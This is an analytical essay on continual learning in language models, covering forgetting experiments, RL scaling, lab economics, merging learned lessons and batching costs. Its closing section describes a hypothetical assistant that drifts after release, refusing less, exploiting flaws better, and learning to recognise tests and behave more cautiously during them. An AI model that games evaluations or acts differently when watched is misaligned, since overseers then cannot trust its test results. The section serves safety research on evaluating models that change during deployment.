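Greenblatt uses some arithmetic to show how far models are from people in learning from each attempt. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon:

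10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If a lab had a method that learned as much as a person from the same experience and computation, one training run could give a single model 3,300 lifetimes' worth of learning. Greenblatt says such a model would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Grok 4's training run already amounted to about 1,700 lifetimes, but the model was not vastly superhuman. So current methods must learn less efficiently than people do, and any method that matches people may need far more computation for each example.

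That extra computation might be affordable for a single job. By the formula C = 6ND, training a trillion-parameter model once on the 5.6 million tokens a person hears and reads in six months takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one Nvidia H100 chip could do in roughly a day. If a better method needed a thousand times as much, a thousand chips could do it in a day. Serving a separate set of weights to each customer would cost more, but a method that turns the extra computation into learning is still missing.

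Even if the difference is one of degree, it won't necessarily close soon. When another reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more efficient, Greenblatt said there wasn't great public evidence of recent improvement in the algorithms. He inferred progress partly from how much the labs would gain from it. He also expected them to get around the inefficiency by using many practice tasks and by training a model once and deploying it many times. He thought AI research would probably be fully automated before any model learned on the job as efficiently as the best people.

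### Experiments with learning and forgetting

Forgetting is the easier part to measure, and researchers have reduced it considerably in small models. One approach uses memory layers, which Rigby's *The Continual Learning Problem* describes as parts of a network that contain millions of tiny experts, of which the model uses only a few for each token. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by changing only the memory entries that it used much more for the new text than for ordinary text. The model's score on unrelated questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent after LoRA and 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, although all three methods taught it the new facts about equally well. LoRA leaves the original weights alone, so the large drop shows that doing this doesn't by itself protect what a model knows.

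Researchers at MIT tested something closer to Patel's idea of a model that sets its own exercises. In their 2025 system, SEAL, a model reads a passage, writes out its implications, and fine-tunes itself on what it has written. Reinforcement learning rewards the written material that leads to better answers after fine-tuning. Without the passages in front of it, the model correctly answered 33.5 per cent of questions about them after training on the passages alone, and 47 per cent after training on its own material. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. The rewards also depended on questions with known answers, which a podcast host doesn't have.

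Google has tried changing the network's design. Its Nested Learning method, published in November 2025, gives a network fast layers that adapt immediately and slow layers that preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. It had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, while the publication Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". Google had not tested whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real settings.

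In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, a way to connect the context window to the weights. It trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a LoRA addition containing the document's contents, without a separate round of fine-tuning. When a reader offered this as a counterexample, Byrnes called it a cool idea but not real continual learning, because he wants a system that can develop new concepts. Patel's editor needs less than that, but more than the contents of a document.

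Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would have to remember old experiences, collect its own training data from new ones, and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, also believes that researchers spent years on the wrong problems. A model's ability to avoid forgetting is therefore only modest evidence that it could improve at a job, since it could remember everything and still fail to notice what went wrong.

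### What companies offer

ChatGPT and Claude both have memory features that work by keeping notes. Lambert found that ChatGPT's had become much better by August 2025, and said that without such features language models were "hopeless" at continual learning. But these features don't change the model's weights, and in August 2026 Patel still described models that improve from session to session as a future development. Sholto Douglas had predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer.

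New companies are trying to go further. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin and Dan Biderman founded Engram to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model would have the knowledge of a company that an employee gains over several years. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backpropagation algorithm, which regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units to preserve its ability to learn. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning, but the interview is not evidence that the method works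 at that size.

The programming tool Cursor has learned from its users in a narrow way since 2025. Its autocomplete model suggests the next edit, and Cursor retrains it on whether users accept the suggestions, releasing new versions several times a day. Cursor reported that one such model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. All users share the same model, so it learns what programmers in general accept rather than how a particular company works. Feedback is also unusually easy to collect, because users judge each suggestion within seconds.

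A co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, commenting on Patel's June 2025 essay, expected labs to extend this sort of retraining to agents in general, fine-tuning them every week and eventually every day on more and more data from real work. He called it a "janky" solution that would later be replaced by something better. To retrain an agent that edits a podcast, the lab would need to know which of the week's edits were good, and the audience's response might not be clear until long after that week's training run.

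## What training skills in advance says about the models

A lab can rarely tell whether an agent did its everyday work well, so it trains the agent mostly before release, on tasks it can grade. Patel argued in December 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, that labs wouldn't train models this way if AGI were close. In the same essay, he criticized how people forecast the returns to reinforcement learning and how they explain why companies spend so little on AI.

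### How a lab teaches a skill

Specialist companies sell the labs reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a practice copy of some software, with tasks and a way of scoring the results. One for spreadsheets might contain a firm's accounts and an instruction to forecast next year's cash flow, and its grading program might check certain cells in the finished file. Labelbox, a supplier that sponsored Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), also offers to keep adjusting the difficulty of its tasks.

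Difficulty matters because GRPO favours attempts that beat the group's average. If a model fails all 16 of its attempts at a task, none beats the average, so it learns nothing from them. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt will fail all 16 about 85 per cent of the time.

Labs therefore add a stage called mid-training before reinforcement learning. The model learns to predict examples of the work the lab wants it to do, many written by paid experts. The AI researcher Beren Millidge explains in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that ordinary internet text contains too few examples of an agent carrying out a task. Mid-training raises the model's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to start. It also brings the model close to the desired behaviour, which is necessary because reinforcement learning can change the model only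 slightly.

Patel's December essay quotes an earlier post in which Millidge compares training skills in advance to the era of expert systems, when companies paid experts to turn their thinking into code rather than worked examples. Millidge took the expense of this training as a sign that the models "still lack the critical core of learning", and slightly lengthened his timelines as a result.

### The dilemma

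Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, training them in advance to use Excel and browse the web is pointless, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't practice every program they might ever need, so a model that learned as people do wouldn't have to either. He was puzzled that some people expected AGI soon and were also enthusiastic about scaling up reinforcement learning.

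Patel thinks robotics shows the problem most clearly. With very little practice, a person can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware must be adequate. The robots lack software that learns as quickly as a person does. Without it, companies have to go into a thousand different homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated on the podcast in November 2026, expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Collecting data from more homes might be enough to achieve that, so only a robot that learned an unfamiliar chore in an afternoon would show that someone had found the missing program.

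The dilemma does not cover a lab that expects a human-like learner in three years and needs income until then. Such a lab should buy a $10 million set of spreadsheet lessons that would bring in $20 million within a year, even if a new method were certain to make the lessons worthless in the second year.

Some people told Patel that the labs were training skills in order to build an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to learn from experience. He found this "super implausible" at the time, though he changed his mind in November 2026. He also argued that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so the labs must expect their models to keep generalising poorly. They may expect that, but a lab would also teach a model to make slides simply because consultants pay for that skill.

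### Is it cheaper to teach a skill once?

Another reply is that a lab can teach a skill once and give it to every copy of the model, while learning on the job would repeat the lesson for each user. Let F be the cost of teaching the skill in training, c the cost of one user's copy learning it at work, and n the number of users who need it. Training in advance is cheaper when:

F < n × c

Suppose training a skill in advance costs $3 million, and not having it costs each user who needs it $500 of somebody's time (both figures are invented). Training then saves money once more than 6,000 users need the skill. Far more people than that use a web browser. Patel accepted that it makes sense to train models in advance to use browsers and terminals fluently, and he thinks one of the main advantages AGI will have is that copies can share skills.

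Patel objects that most of a job consists of skills with very small n. At a dinner he attended, a biologist said her work had recently involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel didn't dispute this, but the laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so n is 1, and it would be spending $3 million to avoid a $500 lesson. Even if better tools cut the training cost a hundredfold, training would still cost 60 times as much as the lesson. The biologist will also have another small task next week, which would need its own training process. Patel says that people do a hundred things a day that need judgement or knowledge picked up at work, and that these vary from one day to the next.

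Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, suggested in a comment on the essay that AI systems could build the training processes themselves. Thousands of copies would identify which skills they lacked, create environments and train on them. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but 10,000 copies collecting it at once would have enough in a tenth of the time. Kokotajlo conceded that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars. The macrophage task has the same limitation, because only one laboratory prepares its slides that way.

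Because of cost, common skills would be worth training in advance even if models could learn on the job, which defeats half of the dilemma. The cost of running the models adds to the advantage. In his August 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel estimated that a set of weights runs efficiently only when thousands of conversations use it at once, and that one person with a private set might face a hundredfold penalty. The skills he lists, such as using Excel and browsers, also have the most users. Labs would buy those lessons whatever they expected about AGI, so the purchases are weak evidence of what they do expect. The macrophage example is better evidence for Patel's view because it doesn't depend on guessing the labs' motives.

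### Do the lessons carry over to other work?

When Patel put the dilemma to Dario Amodei in February 2026, Amodei rejected its premise. He said that Anthropic doesn't use reinforcement learning to cover every skill, just as it doesn't use pretraining to cover every possible sentence. He compared the progress of reinforcement learning to the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the labs move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

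If he is right, an Excel lesson is useful mainly for what it teaches a model about other programs, and neither half of the dilemma holds. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how far such lessons carry over. Two models, Qwen with 14 billion parameters and Gemma with 12 billion, both got better at mathematics after training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many other subjects, one improved while the other got worse. After 5,000 programming problems were added to its training, Qwen improved at programming but not in every subject.

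There were also signs of real transfer. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's success rate on an unrelated puzzle called BoxNet from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent. In a sample of 3,840 of the trained model's answers on various tests, 12.7 per cent used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. But on average, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the original.

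Cheng and colleagues used one or two subjects, so their models are more like GPT-1 than GPT-2, and the poor transfer doesn't refute Amodei. To test his plan directly, researchers could train each model on more environments than the last and measure how fast it then learned a program that none of the environments included. Millidge thinks neither kind of training generalises very far. He thinks pretraining only appears to, because predicting the whole internet involves an enormous variety of small tasks. That supports Amodei's plan in principle, but it implies the labs will need an extremely wide range of environments.

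### Computer use

In June 2025 Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would be able to say "go do my taxes", and the agent would search through emails and Amazon orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. Writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel gave three reasons for betting against them:

1. A grade comes only at the end of a long attempt, and processing pictures of a screen takes more computation than processing text.
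2. There is no large collection of recorded computer use to pretrain on. Patel quotes the company Mechanize, which compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980.
3. Simple ideas take years to get working. DeepSeek's recipe for training a reasoning model looks simple, yet by Patel's count two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. (It was closer to eighteen months.)

Patel admitted that text might already have taught models a lot about how software works. Models might also write millions of toy programs to practise on, but he expected his third reason to apply to that too. He thought computer use was in its "GPT 2 era".

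Progress was fast on short tasks. In February 2026 Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in 15 months. He still named computer use as one of the obstacles to deployment and said it had to become more reliable. An agent that completes 70 per cent of such tasks will get through ten in a row less than 3 per cent of the time, if failures are independent. The office trial in which no model met Epoch AI's standard is more recent, but it tested more than computer use.

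Patel's first reason turned out to be mainly about cost. One machine running two-hour attempts produces 12 grades a day, but 10,000 machines produce 120,000. Tasks that take a week because someone has to reply to an email are harder to practise. To practise them quickly, a lab has to simulate the other people as well as the software.

### Does reinforcement learning have a scaling law?

In December 2025 Patel accused people of "laundering" the prestige of pretraining's scaling law to justify optimistic forecasts about RLVR, for which there was no comparable publicly known trend.

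He had already given a reason to expect worse returns. His November 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website breaks down how efficiently a model learns:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Reinforcement learning produces few grades per token because an attempt that receives one grade can take tens of thousands of tokens. Each grade also carries little information because it is usually predictable. A pass-or-fail grade carries one bit of information when the model passes half the time, but only about 0.08 bits on average when it passes 1 per cent of the time.

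For an actual trend, Patel relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Ord started with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, against the computation used in reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computation used in answering (inference). OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but the spacing indicates that each axis covers a factor of about 100.

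- A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points per order of magnitude.
- A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points per order of magnitude.

Reinforcement learning therefore needs roughly twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, which means squaring the factor. A later chart for o3 gave a similar slope, with a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over four orders of magnitude. Ord then needed to compare inference with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining computation, and two earlier estimates put that on a par with 1,000 times more inference. This gives:

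100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× reinforcement learning

Without the rounding, the o1 charts give about 280,000, which is no more affordable.

Ord attributed the impressive early gains from reinforcement learning to how little compute it used at first. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase brings that to only 10 per cent. Once the two use equal amounts, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5. Ord thought there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled up with so little extra compute.

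The weak point in Ord's argument is the slope of the reinforcement learning curve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord had few data points and unlabelled axes, and that better training methods can make the curve steeper. It cites one method with more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope doubled, reinforcement learning would need the same increase in compute as inference for the same gain, and Ord's millionfold increase would fall to a thousandfold.

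The low information content of the grades doesn't explain a shallow slope either. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more computation for every result, its curve would move to the right on Ord's chart but stay just as steep. The curve would flatten only if that multiple grew as training went on.

Millidge once agreed with reasoning like Ord's, but he couldn't reconcile it with models that improve noticeably in as few as ten training steps. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that most of the information in pretraining concerns words that don't affect whether a task succeeds, while all the information in a grade concerns success. This would also explain why models improve so unevenly, because each grade only gives information about the kind of task the lab chose.

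A better-measured trend was in fact available when Patel wrote. Two months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had reported experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the computation used, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run on mathematics problems correctly predicted the next 50,000.

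That forecast covers a factor of two in compute, compared with up to 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4. The curve applies to one model and one set of training problems, and it flattens. If B is 1, a run that uses ten times C_mid has made 91 per cent of its possible gain. The methods had different ceilings, and one change to numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. This evidence suggests that a lab gains more from improving its recipe than from running the old one for longer. It also suggests that Ord's straight line, which he presumed was the middle of an S-curve, can't continue for six orders of magnitude.

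Research in 2026 hasn't produced a general law. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes the results as "less like a single law than a ledger of what changed". Cheng and colleagues could predict mathematics scores at up to about twice the computation used in their fit, but their predictions for programming and planning were less reliable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study using chess, found that models with lower pretraining loss did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Some of the borrowed prestige is therefore deserved, because better pretraining predictably improves the results of reinforcement learning.

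Amodei told Patel that, on a wide variety of tasks, Anthropic sees scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training. Outsiders can't check that, but models did keep improving through 2026. According to Patel, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A run of that length fits Ord's view that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from letting models think productively for longer. Ord worried that users would have to pay for this thinking every time, but the price of a given ability has been falling quickly. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27 per cent on a hard mathematics benchmark took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost.

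### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

People who think the models are already very capable often say that companies are slow to use them because every new technology takes time to spread. Patel calls this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants start working in a new economy straight away, and that AGI could do so in the same way. Patel thinks AGI would find it easier than immigrants do, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and acquire skills from other copies of itself. Hiring it would also be less risky than hiring a person, because an employer that has tested one copy of a model knows what the next will be like.

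Amodei answered that a developer at a big company can install Claude Code as easily as one at a startup, yet startups adopt it many months earlier. At the big company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers have to justify the cost and plan how to give it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Both use the same product, so its limitations can't explain the difference. The comparison with immigrants also leaves out the contracts, references and courts that make it fairly safe to hire a stranger, and firms have little of this for agents.

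Amodei's example shows that delays are real but fairly short. His company's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, so a one-year delay would explain a roughly tenfold shortfall in revenue. He also told Patel that AGI had not arrived, so he wasn't using diffusion as the excuse Patel complains about.

Patel also offers another explanation for why models impress people but earn little. In some work, one weak step ruins the product, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A worker who gets each step of a ten-step project right 90 per cent of the time completes the project 35 per cent of the time, while one who is right 99 per cent of the time completes it 90 per cent of the time. The best people are therefore worth far more than average ones, and comparing a model with the average person overstates what it can earn. Patel expects the effect to reverse, perhaps explosively,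 when models match the best people.

### Wages and revenue

As evidence that models mainly lack ability, Patel compares lab revenue with workers' wages. He wrote in December 2025 that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that lab revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off". In February 2026 he put the wages of all workers at more than $50 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue is enough to check this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Amodei gave an annual revenue rate of about $10 billion for the start of 2026. The table multiplies the quarterly figures by four and uses $20 trillion as a low estimate for knowledge workers.

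| Date | Anthropic's revenue, annual rate | $20 trillion in wages is | $50 trillion in wages is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | 3,600 times as much (3.6 OOMs) | 8,900 times (4.0 OOMs) |
| Start of 2026 | $10 billion | 2,000 times (3.3 OOMs) | 5,000 times (3.7 OOMs) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 290 times (2.5 OOMs) | 740 times (2.9 OOMs) |

Patel's estimate of a gap of four orders of magnitude was about right for Anthropic's revenue alone compared with all workers' wages. The gap between all the labs' combined revenue and knowledge workers' wages was nearer three orders of magnitude. A year later, Anthropic had narrowed its own gap by more than one order of magnitude, though its growth had slowed from 144 per cent in one quarter to 47 per cent in the next.

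Revenue also understates how much work the models do. Labs compete on price, so a lab whose models do $100 worth of work may be able to charge only $10 for it. That would explain a factor of ten in the difference without any lack of ability, and a year's delay in adoption could explain another. Together they would explain most of the difference in 2026, but only if the models could already do the rest of the work. The trials of agents on freelance projects and office tasks suggest they can't.

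In his November 2026 replies to readers, Patel put IT at 1 per cent of the economy. One per cent of $50 trillion in wages is $500 billion. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from programming, an assumption made only for illustration, that would be $34 billion a year, or about a fifteenth of the wages in the field. The gap between revenue and wages would then be much smaller in programming, the work that models do best, as Patel would expect. But Amodei would expect the same thing, because programmers can install a new tool more easily than most workers can.

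## What would follow if models learned from deployment

Labs pay experts to write practice tasks, while users correct the models every day for free, and little of that feedback is used to update the weights. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that serving users takes 30 to 50 per cent of a lab's computation. He thinks it is a waste that none of this work improves the model.

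### One model learning every job

In June 2025 Patel described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" as an alternative to the usual scenario, in which AI systems write the code for smarter successors. In Patel's version, copies of one model take jobs throughout the economy, and each learns its job as an employee would. The lab combines what they have learned into a single model and sends out new copies of it. Ten thousand copies working for one week would have about 190 years of experience between them, though much of it would overlap. People can pass on what they know only by teaching it, which is slow. Patel thought a model that pooled its copies' experience might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved the algorithms again.

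Ryan Greenblatt replied that it might not be so quick if efficient learning takes a lot of computation. Training a trillion-parameter model on the words one person hears and reads in six months would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training it on the experience of a million copies would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's training run. But if matching how well a person learns from those words took a thousand times as much computation, the lab would need the equivalent of about 70 Grok 4 runs every six months.

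In December 2025, Patel still expected learning on the job to be the main source of AI improvement after AGI, though he now puts more weight on automated AI research.

### Combining the lessons

Patel admits he is "glossing over" the difference between updating one user's weights and merging many users' versions into the main model. He grants that merging may be harder but says it will be solved in time.

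The two-weight model that illustrated catastrophic forgetting also shows part of the difficulty of merging what separate copies learn. Both weights start at 1. At one company, a copy learns that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3, so its weights become 3 and 1. At another, a copy learns that inputs of 0 and 1 should give 5, so its weights become 1 and 5. Averaging the copies gives weights of 2 and 3, and the merged model gets both answers wrong. Adding both changes to the original weights gives 3 and 5, which produce both correct answers. But if both companies had taught their copies the first lesson, adding the changes would raise the first weight to 5, and the model would answer 5 instead of 3. A lab with thousands of copies wouldn't know which lessons overlapped.

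Customers may also teach conflicting lessons, in which case the merged model has to track which customer wants what. Other lessons are confidential, so a copy that has learned a firm's pricing plans must not reveal them to a competitor.

Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents could bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them in batches, without arithmetic on the weights. Patel favours on-policy self-distillation, in which the base model attempts a task without seeing the record of a work session. Training then moves its prediction for each token towards the prediction the same model makes with that record in its context window. A lab could mix sessions from many companies in one training run.

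This kind of training still needs a lot of data. Patel points out that the online learning systems in use learn the same thing for all users. Cursor's autocomplete model draws on more than 400 million requests a day. Merging should therefore work best for lessons that thousands of users repeat, and worst for lessons specific to one user, such as how a single laboratory prepares its slides.

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work with someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and pass on what it learned to the base model. One grade for a week's work gives very little information about which parts were good. A user who approved the work without noticing a mistake could help spread that mistake to every other customer's agent.

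### Why he expected no runaway winner

Microsoft head Satya Nadella had said it would be "game, set, match" for a company whose model learned continually. In December 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel agreed that this would be true if a complete solution appeared suddenly, but he expected a broken early version instead. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that models could learn from examples in their context, and labs are still improving that ability. He thought continual learning would progress in the same way and take another five to ten years to reach the human level.

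Competitors would also catch up. By using the new feature, they could work out how it was built, then copy it and improve it slightly. Patel noted that people had expected chat users and synthetic data to give one lab a lasting lead, but neither had. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that labs keep up by poaching each other's staff, hearing rumours and reverse-engineering products.

His other reason was that copies doing the same job would have less and less to teach one another. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see nothing important that the others had missed. He guessed that the returns might follow a power law in the number of copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone copy gets 30 per cent of the steps in its work wrong, and that n copies sharing their lessons get this proportion wrong:

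e(n) = 0.30 × n^(−1/3)

| Copies sharing lessons | Steps done wrong | 100-step projects without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30% | 74% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.24% | 79% |

Going from one thousand copies to two thousand prevents six mistakes in every thousand steps, while going from one million to two million prevents only about six in every ten thousand. On these numbers, a lab with a million copies is at little disadvantage against a rival with two million, as Patel argued. But the last column shows that doubling the number of copies raises the success rate on long projects by four or five percentage points in both cases, because one mistake anywhere ruins the project. Customers who buy whole projects might therefore still prefer the larger lab.

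### Competition between the labs

In August 2026, Patel published eight predictions about what will change once models learn from use on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. Some depend on labs pooling lessons from many customers, and others depend on each customer's copy of the model learning separately.

| Subject | Prediction | Where the learning happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and regulation | Rules based on checks before release will become outdated | Either |
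| Safety and regulation | Labs will have to change how they align models | Either |
| Competition | AI minds will become more diverse | Separate copies |
| Competition | The returns to being ahead will accelerate | Pooled |
| Competition | Labs will release their best models sooner | Pooled |
| Competition | Customers will find it expensive to switch | Separate copies |
| Competition | Labs will reward or pressure customers to share their sessions | Pooled |
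| Cost | Serving personalised models will favour large organisations | Separate copies |

The prediction about accelerating returns is hard to reconcile with his December essay. Patel now says that the best model will attract more users with harder work, learn from their feedback and improve further. He doesn't say why imitation and diminishing returns would no longer prevent this. One possible reason is that the December argument concerned many copies doing the same job. An agent may learn almost nothing as the millionth consultant but a great deal as the first agent in a chip factory, so a leading lab could gain more from the variety of its customers than from their number. A rival can work out a method by using the product, but it can't get the data from another lab's sessions that way. This makes a lasting lead more plausible than it seemed in December, though not certain, since rivals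 would have their own customers.

Lock-in conflicts less with the earlier essay because it doesn't require a runaway winner. Three equally good labs could each keep their own customers. Patel can now start a program with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. But once a model has spent months learning a company's ways, he says, changing supplier would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one from scratch. Suppose an agent does work worth $10,000 a month, and a replacement would average half that for its first six months before catching up. Switching would cost the customer $30,000, so the current supplier could charge nearly that much extra in total before the customer left.

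Patel's December essay gives a reason to doubt that switching suppliers would cost so much, since the AI worker he described could read all of a firm's files in minutes. A company that kept complete records of its old agent's sessions could train a new supplier's model on them. The cost of leaving will depend partly on whether contracts let customers keep those records and use them this way.

Patel expects companies to see the danger, and he expects labs to press them anyway to let models train on their difficult, valuable work. Labs might offer discounts to customers who agree, much as Google gives away search, or they might withhold their best models from those who refuse. In the narrated version on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says the deals for new users of coding products are an early example.

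The pressure to release sooner makes releases less safe. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel says that a lab whose models learn from use would lose four months of experience by waiting. But some of that time was useful for safety, because in April Anthropic gave an early version only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software against a model with its hacking ability, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

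Patel welcomes the prospect of more diverse minds. He counts fewer than five prominent ones today, all trained on much the same data. Diversity would weaken another of his December arguments, that an employer who has tested one copy knows what the next will be like. Two copies that had spent a year at different firms might behave quite differently. Frequent merging would make them more alike again, so variety would probably be lowest at the labs that pool the most lessons.

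### Why private weights favour large firms

A chip that runs a language model has to read the weights from memory and then multiply by them. It can read them once and use them for many conversations at the same time, which is called batching. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from May 2026, Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, works out how large a batch should be. For a batch of B sequences, each step takes at least:

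time to multiply = B × active parameters / multiplications per second

time to read = total parameters / parameters read per second

Total and active parameters differ because DeepSeek V3 is divided into many "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. With a small batch, the chip spends most of its time reading while its arithmetic units wait. The two times are equal when:

B = (multiplications per second / parameters read per second) × (total parameters / active parameters)

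The first ratio is about 300 on most of these chips and has stayed fairly stable from one generation to the next. For the second, Pope says that DeepSeek uses 32 of its 256 experts, a ratio of 8:

B = 300 × 8 = 2,400

This estimate is low. Pope also gives the model's size as 700 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. That ratio of about 19 raises the batch to 5,700. The calculation leaves out each conversation's stored context, which the chip also has to read, and Pope says companies generally use batches two or three times larger than the formula suggests.

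A person with private weights cannot batch their requests with other people's. For a single sequence, the chip reads only the active parameters, but reading each one takes 300 times as long as multiplying by it. Each token therefore costs about 300 times as much as in a full batch, which agrees with Patel's estimate of a more than hundredfold penalty. A firm running 240 sequences at once would spread the time spent reading the whole model over 240 sequences instead of 2,400, and would pay about ten times the minimum per token.

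Patel remarked to Pope that 2,000 simultaneous users didn't seem like many. That is true for a model everyone shares, since at roughly 60 tokens a second each, they would make up about a thousandth of the traffic Pope remembered Google reporting for Gemini. A single organisation would find it much harder to keep 2,400 sequences active. If its agents spend half their time waiting for people or other software, it needs 4,800 of them at work. A big bank might have that many, but a podcast with a few editors would not. Small firms in the same trade could share a set of weights, but each would then be helping to train its competitors' agents.

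Small customers' disadvantage would largely disappear if learning a customer's job changed little enough of the model to fit into a LoRA addition, a condition that Patel includes in his prediction. All customers could then share the main weights in one batch. If the addition had 1/256 as many numbers as the tables it modified, reading it for one user would take 300/256, or about 1.2, times as long as the multiplications for a token. The total cost would roughly double instead of rising 300-fold.

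### Safety checks on a model that keeps changing

Laboratories and government institutes test a model before its release and assume that the public will use the same model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes how this assumption would fail for an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot passes its tests, then starts to learn from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. People who complain about a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate reason, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. The test report then no longer describes CodeBot, even though nobody has attacked it.

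Small changes can accumulate unnoticed if a lab compares each version of a model only with the one before it. Suppose CodeBot refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests at release, and each day's update lowers that rate by a thousandth of its current value. It would refuse 96 per cent after a month, 90 per cent after three months and 83 per cent after six.

Patel wrote that he wasn't aware of much research on keeping a model safe through constant updates, but there is some. A survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), treats "continual alignment" as a subject of its own. In its general formula, training improves the model's fit to current preferences and penalises it for departing from behaviour that developers have already approved. Further training can damage a model's safety training even when the new material is harmless, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses methods against catastrophic forgetting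 to prevent this.

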